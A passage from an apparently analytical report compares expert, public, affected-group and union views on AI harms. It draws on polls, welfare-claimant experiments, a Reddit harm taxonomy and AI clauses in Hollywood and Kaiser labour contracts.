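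On copyright, the comparison depends on whether "don't know" answers are counted. Loakman and Lin found that the public was much keener than practitioners to require consent for training on copyrighted work. In the London survey, by contrast, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators. In a separate 2023 poll, 37% of the UK public agreed, but a quarter answered "don't know", against 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, the public's figure rises to 49%, almost the same as the university researchers'.

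That still doesn't reproduce Loakman and Lin's 26-point gap. They asked people how much they agreed with a statement, whereas the London question also included an opt-out system as an answer option, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have backed a consent rule.

### What else differs between the groups

Experts in these surveys are mostly men. Men made up 93 of the 119 experts in the German study and 81% of the London researchers. Women tend to be more wary of AI, so this imbalance could make experts look less worried than the public, regardless of their expertise.

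Pew Research Center figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the gender mix of its experts explains little of their gap with the public. Among the experts, 11% of men and 24% of women were more concerned than excited about AI. If half of the experts had been women, the overall share would have been about 17.5% instead of 15%, and the gap would have shrunk from 36 points to about 33. Gender explains even less of the gap on job loss, because male and female experts felt much the same about it. It could affect how other harms rank, since female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. In the London survey, too, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

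Education is harder to separate from expertise. In the London sample, 71% had a PhD, and none of these three comparisons sets experts against equally educated people from other fields. More education doesn't reliably make people less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which more educated people, and those who knew more about ChatGPT, saw greater risks in AI. But on one question the best-educated group was the least worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters in 2023 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The students were also younger and answered a year later in a different setting, so education may not explain the difference.

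The surveys also differ in country and date. The researchers in the London survey worked in 92 countries and answered in mid-2024, while the official British survey covered one country in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between their UK respondents and the rest, so the difference in countries is a less serious problem. In the German study, experts answered in English and the public in German. Only about 4% of the experts invited to the London survey, and roughly a quarter of those invited to the German study, ended up in the results. Experts who enjoy working on AI may have been more willing to answer.

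### How the question can reverse the result

In Australian surveys, the concerns people report about AI vary with the question asked. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as Australians' top concerns. When Roy Morgan, a polling company, asked in October 2025 why people thought AI created more problems than it solved, the most common answers were a loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%) and inaccuracy (19%). These results alone would suggest that Australians rarely think about catastrophe.

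But when Roy Morgan (2025) asked about extinction directly, one in four Australians said AI posed a risk of it within two decades. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they may leave out beliefs they hold. A direct question picks up those beliefs, along with views that people may have formed on the spot.

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which the University of Queensland ran in early 2024, asked 1,141 Australians to choose three AI priorities for their government. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes was the most common choice. At least a quarter of respondents chose reducing job losses, which ranked lower. On this question, Australians look more like the Delphi panel than the London researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry.

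One possible reason is that a question about government steers people towards problems they can't handle themselves. Someone worried about their own job might still think only the state can stop a disaster. The wording matters too, because "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" is broad enough to include a cyberattack or a faulty medical system. Some respondents may have chosen it without having anything like extinction in mind. Extinction was a separate option and ranked lower, though at least a quarter of respondents chose it.

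How highly people rank AI also depends on the alternatives they are given. Canberra Daily reports on surveys of more than 12,000 people by the National Security College at the Australian National University, conducted in November 2024 and July 2025. Respondents judged how serious 15 threats to the country were, and hostile use of AI came first, with 77% concerned, ahead of a severe economic crisis and disruption to critical supplies. By contrast, in the poll that asked US voters for their top two issues, only 6% included AI.

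Experts' answers also change with the question. The London researchers put use of data without consent among their top three concerns when they could pick from a list, but when they wrote down one main worry, only 4% mentioned privacy and 1% training data. Saeri and colleagues found that the Delphi panel, too, ranked harms in a different order for concern than for severity. Comparing the public's spontaneous worries with experts' answers to a form about catastrophe is therefore misleading, because much of the apparent disagreement would come from how the questions were asked. Only an experiment, such as one that varies the news headlines people see, can show how much attention itself changes their answers.

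### What people would give up

SARA's 2025 survey of 933 Australians gives a better idea of what people would sacrifice to reduce AI risks than a list of worries does. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

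These answers suggest that the public's concern about catastrophe goes beyond selecting it from a list. They are weaker evidence of how likely people think catastrophe is, because the question supplied the 5% figure. Someone who thinks the real risk is close to zero could support the delay in the hypothetical case and oppose it in practice. The question also left the harm from delay abstract. A ten-year delay might mean cancer patients dying before a treatment arrives, and support might fall if the question included that.

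The 5% is plausible by experts' standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. But the experts weren't asked whether they would accept a ten-year delay, so the Australian result can't show that the public is more cautious than they are.

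### The picture in 2026

Americans' general unease about AI has barely changed since McClain and colleagues' survey. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey described by the research company SSRS, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% in August 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that most Americans also think AI is advancing too quickly and will put their personal information at risk.

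Expectations about jobs have changed more. The share of adults who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew Research Center found the largest increase among people under 30, from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over. Because overall concern stayed flat, this looks more like a change in what Americans expect from AI than a general turn against it. It is unclear whether experts' views have shifted in the same direction, since the figure of 39% who expected fewer jobs is from 2024.

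Australians have become more negative about AI overall. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found in 2026 that 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points since 2024. Another 34% chose the benefits, so almost everyone picked one or the other. The Safe AI Campaign's figure for risks in February 2026 was only 46%, but its poll may have offered a neutral answer, which would explain much of the difference. A sudden change of opinion is an unlikely explanation.

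The most striking result of 2026 turns the usual gap around. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. In 2024, McClain and colleagues had found the opposite: 35% of the public but only 20% of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years. (The two figures of 35% measure different things, a probability in one case and a share of people in the other.)

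Two years of rapid progress in AI may have made experts more pessimistic, but the definitions could also explain the reversal. McClain and colleagues left "major harm" undefined, and many people probably imagined something much worse than an accident that kills 50 people. A single failure at a chemical plant or on a railway could kill that many. Experts most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which the public may not have thought of.

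The experts were also different people, since McClain and colleagues recruited theirs from conferences, while the institute has a standing panel that regularly answers forecasting questions. Asking that panel the seven questions about concern would help show whether experts now worry more than the public or just think a disaster on this scale is more likely.

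## What surveys and workshops with specific affected groups find

The people most affected by a particular AI system, such as welfare claimants, usually make up a small part of a national sample, so the average reveals little about their views. Governments use AI to decide welfare claims faster, but some of these systems have wrongly denied people benefits or accused them of fraud. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how much accuracy people would give up for speed, and whether claimants would accept the same trade-off as everyone else.

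### Benefit claimants

In a February 2022 survey, 987 US adults, about a fifth of whom were claiming benefits, each considered 36 imaginary AI systems for deciding benefit claims. A public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim. The AI systems were one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each system, respondents rated whether they would prefer a public servant or the AI, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

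Among the 506 people who answered for themselves, claimants gave all 36 systems a lower average score than non-claimants did. The gap averaged a modest 5.9 points. But only 21% of these respondents were claimants, so the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' score and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that designed its system around the overall average would mostly be following the views of non-claimants. A UK survey of 1,462 people about a real benefit, Universal Credit, produced a similar gap of 5.7 points.

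In these two surveys, claimants liked all the systems less than non-claimants did. A third experiment, in December 2024, tested what each group cared about most by asking 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI systems with different waiting times and error rates. Both groups cared much more about errors than about speed, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

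The baseline was a public servant who took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of claims. By a rough calculation from the results, claimants would accept a false rejection rate of about 33% if it halved the wait, and non-claimants about 34.5%. Claimants were therefore less willing to trade accuracy for speed, although people who need the money might be expected to care more about getting it quickly. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that outsiders don't recognise, but the experiment varied only speed and accuracy, so it couldn't identify them.

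Non-claimants were also poor at guessing what claimants wanted. They overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the first US survey and by 4.2 points in the UK, where accurate guesses earned a small bonus. UK claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed another benefit in the past, made no detectable difference to non-claimants' accuracy. If officials and AI specialists have the same trouble, they can't reliably work out claimants' priorities by imagining themselves as claimants.

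### Transgender, nonbinary and disabled Americans

Other research asks affected groups about AI in general. According to The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI?*, Oliver Haimson's team at the University of Michigan was studying how transgender people understood augmented reality when participants kept bringing up AI unprompted. The team then ran a survey about AI.

*Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), a release from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI), describes the survey of 742 people as nationally representative. But Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, explains that the team combined a representative sample with extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants. This was sensible because an ordinary national sample of this size would include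 very few nonbinary people.

Nonbinary participants had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender participants were also significantly more negative than cisgender participants (those whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth). Among cisgender participants, women were more negative than men. Disabled participants were more negative than nondisabled ones, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition.

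The team asked participants how positively they saw AI, whether they thought it would improve their lives or jobs, and whether they planned to use it. These questions measured overall attitudes toward AI, so the survey can't show whether the groups would rank its harms differently from the general public. UMSI mentions specific harms, such as facial recognition that misgenders people and healthcare models designed without disabled patients in mind, as possible reasons for the distrust, but participants didn't rank them.

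That explanation fits less easily with the finding that Black participants viewed AI more positively than white participants did, even though researchers have documented racial bias in hiring algorithms and police use of AI. Haimson suggests that Black participants' more positive view may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to the technology, and doesn't take it as a sign that AI works well for Black communities.

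*From tools to thieves* (2025), which asked Americans for metaphors for AI, also found that non-white participants trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it. However, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) calls race an inconsistent predictor of attitudes, and cites a 2023 survey in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. People may be hopeful about AI in general and still not want it to make a particular decision about them. If so, surveys of general attitudes will miss some of the concerns that matter most for regulation.

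Attitudes also vary within a group. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why some LGBTQ+ people ask chatbots for health and relationship advice while others refuse. It cites research showing that a chatbot can seem to affirm transgender people while perpetuating subtler forms of transphobia. A user might find such a chatbot helpful and never report a harm.

### Who puts fairness first

In a 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues asked different groups to choose between priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* compares a representative US sample of 516 people, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 140 AI practitioners, after excluding respondents who failed attention checks.

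Each participant chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a set of 12. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, more than chose any other value, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers most often chose safety, performance and privacy. Practitioners' choices were more spread out. They chose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the representative sample did, and safety and performance less often.

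Practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important overall than the public did, and they also ranked the values differently, placing more emphasis on fairness. About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. Recruitment may explain more of the gap, since 156 of the original 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI ethics may care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

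The public's choice of safety is also different from the Delphi panel's concern about catastrophe. The survey defined a safe system as one that works reliably and whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm. Its scenarios involved a bank, a clinic, an advertiser and a film streaming service.

When fairness conflicted with performance, people who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness, whereas liberals were. Perhaps those who had experienced discrimination thought an inaccurate system would endanger them too, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons. People who reported discrimination did favour fairness more often than others when it conflicted with privacy, for example when a developer would need to collect sensitive data to treat everyone equally.

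Women and Black respondents differed from other people mainly in degree, rating most of the values as more important. Black respondents also differed on one trade-off, as they were more likely to put safety ahead of people's autonomy. The practitioner sample was 40% women and 2.2% Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the public. These demographic differences explain about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings, so hiring a more diverse workforce would probably narrow the gap only a little.

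Crowdworkers' answers differed little from the public's. But the survey questions were about banks and clinics, not the software that assigns crowdworkers their tasks and pays them. Respondents also had to choose from a list of 12 values, most of which came from published ethics guidelines, so the survey couldn't detect unusual concerns that the list left out.

### Harms that expert lists merge or leave out

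People also write about such concerns online without being asked. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Their team, mostly based at Google, used a language model to find about 575,000 posts about AI harms and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. They built these categories from the posts alone before comparing them with the 24 risks in the MIT repository, the list the Delphi panel used.

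The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks, partly covered eight and missed three. Rowe and colleagues also found several harms that they considered absent from the expert list, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and grief over the loss of an AI companion. Most of these harms are closely related to one of the 24 risks defined by Saeri and colleagues, but the expert definition is more abstract or concerns a different part of the problem.

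| Harm that people describe | Closest expert risk | What the expert definition merges or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An app pays drivers or data labellers unpredictably | Inequality and unemployment | Pay that workers can't predict |
| A company trains AI on users' data and makes it hard to opt out | Loss of privacy | Objections to the training itself, even if nothing leaks |
| A company changes or withdraws an AI companion | Overreliance and unsafe use | Grief at the loss, as opposed to the attachment |
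| Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a real person | Fraud and scams | Sexual imagery is one example among plagiarism, blackmail and impersonation |
| A system rejects or bans someone who can't reach a human | Lack of transparency | The ability to get a decision changed |

These differences can affect government policy. A regulator concerned about emotional dependence on AI companions might require products that discourage attachment. Someone grieving for a discontinued companion might want the company to give notice or keep the old version running. Both harms are real, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

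The most important omission from the 24 expert definitions is probably the inability to contest a decision, since none of them mentions an appeal. The closest one covers AI decisions that are hard to understand, which can make errors difficult to correct and companies difficult to hold accountable. But a bank could explain its reasons clearly and still refuse to reconsider. The survey by Jakesch and colleagues included "mechanisms for appeal and recourse" in its definition of accountability. More than 60% of the US public put accountability among their top five values, but the definition also covered legal liability, so it is unclear how many people had appeals in mind.

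Yet a right of appeal may not make people much more willing to accept AI. In the UK welfare survey, Dong and colleagues told a randomly chosen group that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it made no statistically significant difference to how willing they were to accept the AI. One possible reason is that a claimant who wins an appeal has still gone without money in the meantime. People may want fewer mistakes as well as a way to challenge them.

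Artists raise a different problem because they may not want any role in AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studied queer artists in the United States who refuse to use generative AI. The expert category for creative work, the devaluation of human effort, emphasises disruption to industries and a lower appreciation of human skill, but doesn't mention permission to use someone's work. An artist who objects to the lack of permission might still object if the industry were thriving. Even these artists were more comfortable with AI used for support work. According to the study, other artists, such as full-time screenwriters, may feel differently.

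Reddit posts are useful for finding harms but much less useful for ranking them. User frustration, such as complaints about subscriptions, appeared in 45% of the posts, errors and fabrications in 16%, and psychological distress in 14%. Those figures measure how often people posted about each problem, so they don't show that frustration is a worse harm than distress. In a check of the model's filtering, about three in ten of the posts it had selected weren't really about AI harms. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

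The selection rules probably also affected which harms were missing. Power centralisation, which the Delphi panel ranked fourth for severity, was one of the three expert risks that the Reddit categories didn't cover. Rowe and colleagues explain that posts on such topics were too rare to form a category, and attribute this to Reddit's focus on everyday experience. But they also excluded hypothetical harms unless the writer expressed distress, so a calm post about AI companies gaining too much power might not have counted.

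Incident records are another check on expert lists. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared risks named by developers, risks named by researchers and harms in an incident database. Malicious use made up more than 22% of the recorded harms, but 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. Harms linked to human interaction and social engineering (manipulating a person into doing something) were also more common among incidents than in expert reports. These shares don't measure severity, and an incident database has gaps too, because a striking scam is more likely to be reported than a small, unexplained pay cut.

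### How the method and the sample change the answer

Workshops can bring out harms that a short survey misses, but the exercise also influences what people say. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with two groups that used stories, one of which also had an interactive discussion. It sorted the harms participants named into 17 types. In the control group, 79% of answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. Cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology came up only in the discussion group.

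The study measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each type. If everyone names the same type of harm, H is 0, and it rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories alone and 3.70 with discussion. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread, which works out at about 5, 8 and 13.

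This effect is large, and it complicates comparisons between a workshop for an affected group and a poll of the public. The group could appear to have much broader concerns because its members had longer to think and a story to react to. A fair comparison would give both groups the same exercise. A story might also suggest harms that people wouldn't otherwise consider important. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a design that helps with this problem. It randomly assigned participants either to say what could go wrong in a scenario or to see a failure and say how likely it was.

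Many studies of specific groups are also very small. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), on how image generators portray people who aren't cisgender, surveyed 35 people, all of whom had some familiarity with AI and 30 of whom were white. Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate* reports on 58 Black women whom researchers recruited through community and personal networks. Samples like these can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of 58 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and people recruited through networks tend to know each other and may think alike. Larger studies are scarce in some areas. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, in *Promise or Peril?*, note that little research has examined what Black people think about AI in healthcare.

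Sharing a gender or ethnicity with a group doesn't guarantee sharing its priorities, so putting a few prominent members of each group on an expert panel may not represent the rest. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 US adults with 100 influential people in AI chosen by Time magazine in 2023. The adults repeatedly chose which of two hopes or fears deserved money, and their choices produced a ranking. The concerns that influential women and people of colour mentioned most often were a poor match for those that ranked highly among women and people of colour in the public. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since the influential people were giving interviews about their own work and weren't deciding how to spend money.

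Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Jakesch and colleagues expected surveys outside the West to reveal even starker disagreements about values, and Moreira and colleagues cite research finding that Indian internet users were more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries. The Delphi panel also included few people from Latin America, the Caribbean or Africa. Of the 211 members whose region Saeri and colleagues list, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two were from Africa. One person on the Time list warned about poor working conditions for African workers who help develop AI, but none of the 24 expert definitions mentions the people who do this work.

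## What unions ask for and win in contracts

People who answer a survey can call every harm on the list very important without giving anything up. In contract talks, an employer will concede only so much, so a union that insists on one demand usually has to accept a smaller pay rise or drop something else. Its bargaining agenda (the list of demands it brings to the talks) and the contract it signs are therefore evidence of what it is willing to give up other things to get.

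But employers largely determine how hard each clause is to win. A company may readily agree to give notice of new software, which costs little, and refuse to rule out layoffs because that promise could be very expensive. Contracts would then contain far more notice clauses than layoff clauses, even if every member cared more about layoffs.

A small group makes the trade-offs in contract talks. In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) asked US union members how their local union had prepared for its last contract talks. Among those who remembered when the talks took place, 70% said the union had surveyed members about the contract, but only 41% said it had invited them to bargaining sessions. A contract partly reflects what union leaders think their members want or will accept.

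### The main types of clause

Some AI clauses require employers to tell workers about a system, while others go as far as banning certain uses of it. Most of the examples below come from two negotiations. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital operator, agreed to an AI article with the Alliance of Health Care Unions in August 2025, and UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025) contains the text. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated a film and television contract in 2026, and the source for it is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The job-security example comes from an older Kaiser agreement, which Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, say is still in force.

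| Type of clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance | Introduce the monitoring |
| Consultation | Five union and five management representatives discuss Kaiser's larger AI projects and make recommendations | Reject the recommendations |
| Human review | Kaiser's AI must complement clinical judgement, with human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate" | Dispute when review is appropriate |
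| Limits on monitoring | Film producers may not use actors' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security systems | Use them for the film or for security |
| Consent and pay | A producer who uses a digital replica that an actor already had must get the actor's consent and pay at least the day rate | Offer the part to someone else |
| Job security | Kaiser must protect workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change | Change what the job involves |

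Most of these clauses govern how an employer uses AI but let it decide whether to use it. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, makes a similar point about the 2026 contracts of Hollywood's writers, actors and directors. Some unions have won more. Hollywood directors renewed a rule that a person must do their work, according to their guild, the DGA (2026). Tsipursky's *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* (2026) reports that Microsoft must notify the union at the game developer ZeniMax and bargain with it before introducing certain AI systems there.

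Tsipursky also describes a dispute at the news site Politico, which shows that even rules about procedure can change what an employer does. The journalists' union objected to AI products that had produced inaccurate material without adequate editorial review or safeguards negotiated with the union. An arbitrator, who settles disputes over what a contract requires, found that management had broken the agreement. Politico later dismantled the tools, so the staff contract ended up protecting readers as well.

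The broadest collection of such clauses is *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory from the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Kresge reviewed more than 500 union contracts and included provisions from over 175 of them, or roughly a third. That fraction is not an estimate of the share of union members who have such protection, because Kresge designed the inventory to document what unions have negotiated, and contracts vary widely in how many people they cover.

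Not all the relevant clauses mention AI. In Technically's *Automation meets arbitration*, Kresge says that unions have negotiated over technological change for decades, although recent agreements are more specific about particular systems. A search of Kaiser's contracts only for "artificial intelligence" would miss the layoff protection, which probably matters more to many workers than the new contract article.

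### What Hollywood writers and actors gave up

In early 2026, more than 97% of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) members who voted approved a bargaining agenda for talks with the studios, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda*. The guild wanted more money for its health and pension plans, higher minimum pay, higher payments when streaming services reuse work, stronger rules against unpaid work, and broader AI protections. Members approved the agenda as a whole, so the vote doesn't show where they ranked AI. The agenda was deliberately general and didn't specify which AI protections the guild would seek.

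Hollywood writers' demands included payment when a studio lets an AI company train on their scripts. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) calls this a key demand that the studios did not meet. Under the final terms, a company must notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment (WGA, 2026). Writers also kept the protections they had won in 2023, such as the rule that a company can't require a writer to use AI software (WGA, *Know Your Rights*).

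The WGA won much more for its health plan, which it expects to receive at least $321 million extra over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. When the guild last sought an increase for the plan, in 2017, it expected $66 million over three years. The guild's leaders told members that rescuing the plan was their most significant accomplishment.

The trade is weak evidence that writers worry much more about health insurance than about AI, though that may well be true. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* cites people with knowledge of the talks, who said the studios didn't want to set a price for AI licences because none of them was about to sign one.

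Suppose, with invented figures, that a payment clause would earn writers $200 million if the studios licensed their scripts, and that there was a 10% chance of this happening during the contract. The clause's expected value would be $20 million, so a sensible union would give it up for $280 million in health funding, even if every member thought AI training was the worst thing happening to the profession. A union weighs an offer against what the clause would deliver during the contract, which can be much less than the size of the harm.

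The writers also made a less visible concession on AI. Their new contract lasts until May 2030, so they gave up the chance to renegotiate its AI terms in 2029. Hollywood contracts had run for three years since the 1940s, but the studios wanted longer ones. TheWrap reports that unions would need significant concessions from the studios to agree to this while AI was developing so quickly, and that the studios were willing to make the record health offer as one of them.

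Actors had a similar experience with synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't based on an identifiable actor. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that a production using one pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. The idea became known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites studio sources who said this was out of the question because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

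Under the final terms, producers declare that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain with it. If they break these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value." The union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and hopes the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

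The same union did better with advertisers. In its contract for commercials, SAG-AFTRA won provisions that it says remove the economic advantages of using synthetic performers. Both contracts cover a similar threat to members of the same union, so they probably differ more because of the employers than because of how much actors feared being replaced.

A large majority for a contract can be weak evidence of members' priorities. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted on the film and television deal approved it, but turnout was 19.3%. This means that fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes.

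### How the demands changed at Kaiser

The Kaiser talks are unusually well documented, because Kochan and colleagues watched them. The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. It and Kaiser each sent 17 representatives to a group that spent more than 150 hours on AI. (Kochan had earlier advised both sides on how to involve workers in AI decisions, and the researchers couldn't attend management's private meetings, so they may have understood the union side better.)

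Union representatives repeatedly asked for a full inventory of the AI tools Kaiser already used. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, partly because different parts of the organisation buy their own technology. The final text provides for a joint task force that shares information about planned systems and discusses current ones, but not for an inventory.

The sharpest disagreement was over when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", meaning when someone first decides what problem a technology should solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and delay, and one said "inception" was so hard to define that it could lead to many formal complaints. The agreed text provides for employee input during a technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem.

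Workers also wanted to know how AI might affect hiring, promotion and discipline. A note in the agreed text moves hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action from the main article to a list of topics the task force may discuss. The unions can raise these subjects, but they did not win a rule about them.

Job losses hardly came up. Kochan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the existing layoff protection, and suspect that people also wanted to seem realistic about AI. Hospital staff may have asked for transparency more often than job security only because they had won layoff protection years earlier, so counting their demands isn't a reliable way to tell which they cared about more. Participants also mentioned fears that Kaiser might misuse patients' data, particularly in Black communities with historical reasons for distrust.

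The two sides settled the AI article on 22 August 2025. Kaiser staff in Oregon were on strike by 14 October, as OPB's *Northwest Kaiser staff reach tentative deal after months of negotiations* (2026) reports, and members did not ratify the contracts until April 2026. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports a wage rise of 21.5%. Since the AI text was already finished, the strike was presumably about pay and other matters. Staff may have been satisfied with the AI terms, or may not have thought better ones were worth a strike.

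### Where union members report protection

Individual cases can't show how common AI clauses are. The survey by Hertel-Fernandez gives a broader picture of one type, clauses on automated management and surveillance. These cover tools that track workers and software that uses the resulting data to schedule, assess or discipline them. In January and February 2025, 1,634 US union members answered questions about whether their contract required their employer to do any of six things:

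- notify workers before introducing such tools
- explain how it will use the data
- limit what it collects
- give workers access to the data
- let them correct it
- let them dispute decisions based on it

About 38% of respondents reported at least one of these provisions, but 42% didn't know. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Notice was the most common provision, at 23%, and the others ranged from 12% to 18%. This pattern roughly fits the idea that employers concede the least burdensome clauses first, but members may also be more likely to remember a clause that leads to announcements.

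Surprisingly, 51% of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported an AI provision, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Older contracts may contain broad technology clauses that members count as covering AI, or some members may be wrong about what their contracts contain.

Hertel-Fernandez compared these answers with a 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, in which 69% reported some form of electronic monitoring. Across nine industries, union members were, if anything, less likely to report contract provisions where monitoring was more common. Retail and manufacturing workers, for example, reported above-average monitoring, but union members in those industries were among the least likely to report such provisions. Members in finance and information were among the most likely to report them.

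Nine industries are too few to establish a precise relationship, and some of the samples were tiny. Only 23 members worked in financial services, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Still, the industries with the most monitoring don't tend to have the most clauses, which they would if contracts were a good measure of harm.

Bargaining power may explain part of the mismatch. Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision, even after Hertel-Fernandez accounted for industry, union and members' characteristics. A union with more determined members might be more likely both to prepare to strike and to win a provision, so the difference doesn't prove that the strike threat won it.

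Among racial groups, by contrast, those who are monitored more do seem more likely to have contract protections. Earlier surveys found that 82% of Black workers and 73% of Hispanic workers reported electronic monitoring, compared with 65% of white workers. Black and Hispanic union members were also more likely than white members to report contract provisions on monitoring.

A contract clause can make a harm look more common by requiring employers to disclose it. In the 2024 survey, unionised workers were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring of their work. Their employers may monitor them more, or may have had to disclose monitoring that other workers never discover.

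A contract clause is reasonable evidence that a union considered a problem real and thought it could do something about it. A missing clause is much harder to interpret, because the union may have been too weak to win one, may already have had protection or may not have cared. Contracts also provide no direct evidence about employees without a union, who make up about nine in ten of the US workforce.

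### What US law makes employers negotiate

The law narrows bargaining further. The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers in the United States, requires employers and unions to negotiate in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. Under the Supreme Court's 1958 decision in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner*, either side may propose other lawful subjects but may not hold up a contract to get its way on them. A union can ask a company to change its products, say, but generally can't strike to force it to agree. (Other laws govern bargaining by public employees.)

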